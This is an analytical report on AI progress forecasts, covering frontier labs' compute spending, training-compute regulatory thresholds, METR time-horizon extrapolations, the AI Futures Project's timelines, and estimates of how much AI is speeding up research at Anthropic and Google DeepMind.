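Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). Growth in new capacity worldwide has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Planned sites also suggest slower growth. The largest data centre would grow from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, or about 2.2-fold a year, although companies may still announce larger ones.

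Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in 2.5 years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's.

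The size of the economy also limits the industry's growth. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI investment at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) expected over $1 trillion in 2027. You calculates that keeping compute growing fourfold a year would require investment to more than double annually, even as chips get cheaper. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of today's world output. You thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Financing is already tight. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed the companies' investment on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

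The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so the next six years' worth of scaling at the old pace would take 20 to 25 years. In You's view, growth must slow unless the economy changes, but it will not stop, because a constant budget still adds chips every year and each generation of chips is better. The effect of the slowdown again depends on how fast methods improve. If compute growth falls from fivefold to about 1.6-fold a year, effective compute grows at 66% of its former pace with sixfold annual efficiency gains, but at only 45% with 1.6-fold gains.

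### Training, experiments and users

Only part of a company's compute goes into the training run that a forecast tracks. Epoch AI has estimated that AI's power use splits about equally between training, experiments and inference. Anthropic's share for serving users is roughly similar. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most went to research and development.

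The R&D share covers both final training runs and experiments, so it can't show how much compute one model took. Anthropic has published a partial breakdown for one week in July. AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Serving users may take a larger share of compute in future. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. A company short of chips must then choose between using them to earn revenue from users and using them to train better models. If it chooses revenue, its training compute will grow more slowly than its total compute, and forecasts based on data-centre construction will overestimate that growth.

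### Rules triggered by training compute

Governments have also used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the US AI Diffusion Framework of 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). These rules are based on the assumption that training compute roughly indicates what a model can do. Epoch AI considers this reasonable for the period when lawmakers drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then took 90% to 99% of training compute. The assumption has become less reliable as developers make more use of distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, whose compute the rules often don't count.

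Ord has argued that inference scaling weakens such rules further, because capability then depends on how much compute someone uses after training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if it used 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. A threshold of 10^26 would cover only the second model. The loophole is harder to exploit for widespread use than for a single attack, because anyone running the first model must pay for the extra inference on every task.

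Defenders reply that a threshold doesn't have to measure danger precisely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) presents it as a first filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, such as capability tests, and says regulators should update it and add other measures. False alarms are tolerable because the tests will clear harmless models. It is a much bigger problem if dangerous models fall below the threshold, and better training methods make that more likely.

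Sam McCandlish of Anthropic warned in December 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone can miss strong models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said the threshold had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

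Lowering the threshold brings in many more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. The recommendations to lower and raise the threshold conflict because they serve different aims. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as the largest training runs grow, while one meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall as training methods improve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, training that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about 15 months.

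International agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters face the same problem. backslashN worries that if 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, a secret project could use published methods on chips that nobody monitors. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. He guesses that matching Claude Fable 5.2 takes more than 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods.

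A limit on a company's total research compute would avoid some of these gaps, because it would also cover experiments and reinforcement learning. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work, and that independent auditors verify the split. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. The cap would not limit how much inference compute customers use on a finished model.

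## Forecasts built on capability trends

Forecasters can also extend a measured capability curve without estimating how much compute a capability needs, but they then assume that compute and research effort will keep growing and methods will keep improving as before.

### From 27 hours to a work-year

Most such forecasts use METR's time horizon. In Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, the best public models reached 27 hours. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long, so reaching it would take 6.2 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and at the long-run doubling time of seven months.

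| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

METR made the same calculation when it introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Starting from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, it projected that models would reach one-month tasks about 4.8 years after o1's release, in the second half of 2029. Faster growth since then has brought that date forward by one to two years.

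These dates depend more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If METR's estimates of human working time are off by a factor of 2.3, the work-year date moves by 1.2 doublings, or four months at the fast rate. Switching from the fast rate to the slow one moves it by 21 months. A gap between performance on tests and on ordinary work could matter almost as much. Naam found a 33-fold gap for OpenAI's own research tasks, which is five doublings, or another 18 months at the fast rate.

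The growth rate may not stay constant either. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. A curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, models would reach a time horizon of one work-year in about 17 months and an infinite one in 36. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, they would reach a work-year in about 29 months. We can't tell from a few noisy doublings which of these curves we are on.

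Even if the forecast date is right, a model with a 2,000-hour time horizon would fail half of the tasks that take a person a working year. That rate would apply only to the kind of well-specified software work that METR tests.

### What slower compute growth would do

The time horizon grew while companies were multiplying their compute every year, so a straight extrapolation assumes that they will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens if they don't. Their model starts from this relation:

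growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They estimate it at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. They assume that efficiency improves only through experiments, so its growth rate is proportional to that of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

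Whitfill and colleagues tested whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after they corrected for models trained away from the compute-optimal split. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, which suggests that returns may diminish.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. In a version of the forecast with diminishing returns, one-week tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

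Longer tasks are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose time horizons double every 3.6 months for one more year, and then compute growth halves. A one-month horizon would arrive before the slowdown and so would not be delayed, but a one-work-year horizon would take 33 months to reach instead of 22.

The sizes of these delays are doubtful because the model has not fitted events since its publication very well. If growth in time horizons were strictly proportional to growth in compute, the logarithm of compute would have had to grow almost twice as fast for the horizons' doubling time to fall from seven months to 3.6. As of late 2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, from July 2025. Research compute may have grown faster than the largest run, but better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are at least as likely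 to explain the faster doubling.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI cannot speed up research without more chips. They tested a version in which human researchers contribute as well as compute. Halving compute growth in that version cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the version assumes that staff grow 1.6-fold a year, OpenAI's historical rate, and a company could add automated researchers much faster.

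### The AI Futures Project's model

That feedback is central to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In the model, effective compute grows until it reaches the amount needed for an Automated Coder, which the group defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Before then, partial automation speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster and brings further automation.

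The forecasters originally used METR's time-horizon trend to set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They chose the time horizon such a system would require at 80% reliability, the current doubling time, and how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. The December 2025 version put full coding automation three to five years later than their earlier model, largely because they expected less help from AI before then.

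*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four after METR revised its tasks and tested new models. He had also cut the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. By simple extrapolation, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and the faster rate shortens each remaining doubling by 1.5 months. There is little evidence for either the three-year or the one-year requirement.

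The group acknowledged this weakness in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they preferred, on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They extrapolated the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help. If that difference doubles each time, a speed-up of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

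The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. If nobody deliberately slows down, they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They use the term for AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

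They reached the new date by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
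| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring because several of the methods use METR's estimate or other data from Anthropic, and an error there would shift their results together. The model's February date also depends on the forecasters' assumptions about the recent past. When they kept only runs with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the model gave later dates.

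Whether this feedback becomes explosive depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI in which a doubling of research input eventually brings 0.95 doublings of efficiency, and labour has a weight of 67% in that input, with experimental compute making up the rest. For a rough calculation, suppose that the number of chips is fixed and that each doubling of efficiency also doubles the labour AI can supply. One doubling of efficiency then leads to another 0.64 (0.67 × 0.95), which leads to another 0.41, and so on. The total is fewer than three doublings, so AI would amplify progress without making it explosive.

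If each doubling of efficiency instead brought more than about 1.6 doublings of AI labour, every round would be larger than the last. This could happen if better methods made AI researchers more skilled and also reduced the compute needed to run them. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to rule out either outcome.

### Later or sooner

The case for later dates is that much of the recent improvement came from increases in compute that companies can't repeat for long. Reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it started from a tiny share of training compute, and users won't pay for ever longer reasoning. Noah Birnbaum's *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that most people didn't move their dates back enough when pre-training seemed to stall. It doesn't suggest returning to the dates people held before scaling laws, because inference scaling and better methods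 had worked better than expected. A commenter who agreed added that post-training may not scale like pre-training, because reinforcement learning can be unstable and gets harder to apply as tasks become more complex.

Expensive reasoning also delays milestones that depend on what a company would choose to do. A company wouldn't replace its engineers with AI that costs more than they do, so an Automated Coder has to be affordable as well as capable. If the first system with the necessary skill cost ten times the affordable price, and prices fell 13-fold a year, the milestone would come about 11 months later.

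The case for earlier dates is that companies can now improve a model through reinforcement learning and inference compute as well as pre-training. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that reinforcement learning also improves better base models more. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training to turn them into models that can automate AI research.

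Forecasters have changed their expectations with each year's results. In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote that he had thought AI could reach an eight-hour time horizon by then if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. They did scale it up, but no large jump followed. He concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that broke the trend. He expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

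In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The table compares several expectations with the results.

| Expectation | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth returns to about its old rate once RL catches up | Epoch index of 161 to 163 in November 2026 | 174 |
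| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 (15 to 40) | Up to 27 hours in November |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Progress at the scenario's pace | About 75% of that pace by July 2026 |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.7 times, if METR is right |
| AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, August 2026 | Less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | About 1.7 times, if METR is right |

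The year's results went against forecasts of an immediate slowdown, and the fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss removed the premise of Birnbaum's argument. But this evidence has not refuted the argument that limits on compute will slow progress, because the supply of compute was still growing fast in 2026 and the projected limits apply mainly from 2028. A forecaster can consistently expect rapid progress until then and slower progress afterwards. On that view, the shift to inference and reinforcement learning brings near milestones forward much more than distant ones.

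AI-assisted research could break this pattern by keeping progress fast after compute growth slows. The two rows on AI's contribution are therefore the most important in the table, but they are also the least certain, since both results come from one assessment of one company.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, had risen 1.9 times as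 fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the scores of unreleased models count against this.

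METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to assess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Lorica, METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

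Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to produce this result. She had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If better methods used to supply half to two-thirds of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times. Improving methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the higher pace, she puts the speedup needed today at about 10 times.

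Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which fits, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from earlier in 2026, gave a best guess of 1.55-fold. It also estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.75 times. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they did from 2021 to 2024. If the code is of the same quality and no wordier, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive.

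A twofold gain would not be enough to explain the acceleration. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, it would make methods improve 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), and total progress about 1.3 times as fast if methods supply two-thirds of it. So either AI's help grew very quickly between spring and autumn, or something else contributed much of the acceleration.

Tadepalli argues that the missing factor is research compute. METR ruled out growth in training compute, which is not the same as compute for experiments. When AI makes researchers K times as productive, a company has good reason to give them K times the compute, since ideas are of little use until tested. In Greenblatt's model, progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

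Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this to METR's 80% and attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained. AI's own contribution would then be a speed-up of about 1.4 times rather than 1.7. One researcher METR interviewed said they were no longer limited by code, only by ideas and compute.

Tadepalli's split assumes that a company can always buy more compute at the same price. If the price rises steeply, the company will buy less, and AI's share of the increase is larger. By his calculation, that share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The split also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, AI was still a cause of the whole increase.

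For a forecast, whether faster research requires more chips matters more than what gets credit for the speedup. A compute shortage would slow the feedback if research speeds up only when companies also run many more experiments, but not if AI labour can replace those experiments. You's figures cover only Anthropic's total compute spending. Quarterly figures for experiments alone would show whether that spending began growing faster when progress sped up.

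Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). This share does not measure how much faster the work gets done, since automating the easy parts of a project saves little time if people still have to do the slow parts.

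Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

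The two statements can both be true. AI can contribute a lot to research while the overall pace stays the same, for instance if ideas are getting harder to find. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the statements. Still, the October statement is better evidence about speed, because it is based on a measured trend, while the November one is based on an executive's judgment. The October statement also shows that Anthropic's acceleration, whatever its cause, was not yet general.

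The forecasts for 2027 also assume that AI will soon be good at choosing what to research. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to these choices, because success takes a long time to confirm. AI research includes designing evaluations, which models did badly at in METR's test. If these skills lag behind coding, companies could automate most of their experiments and still need people to decide which ones to run.
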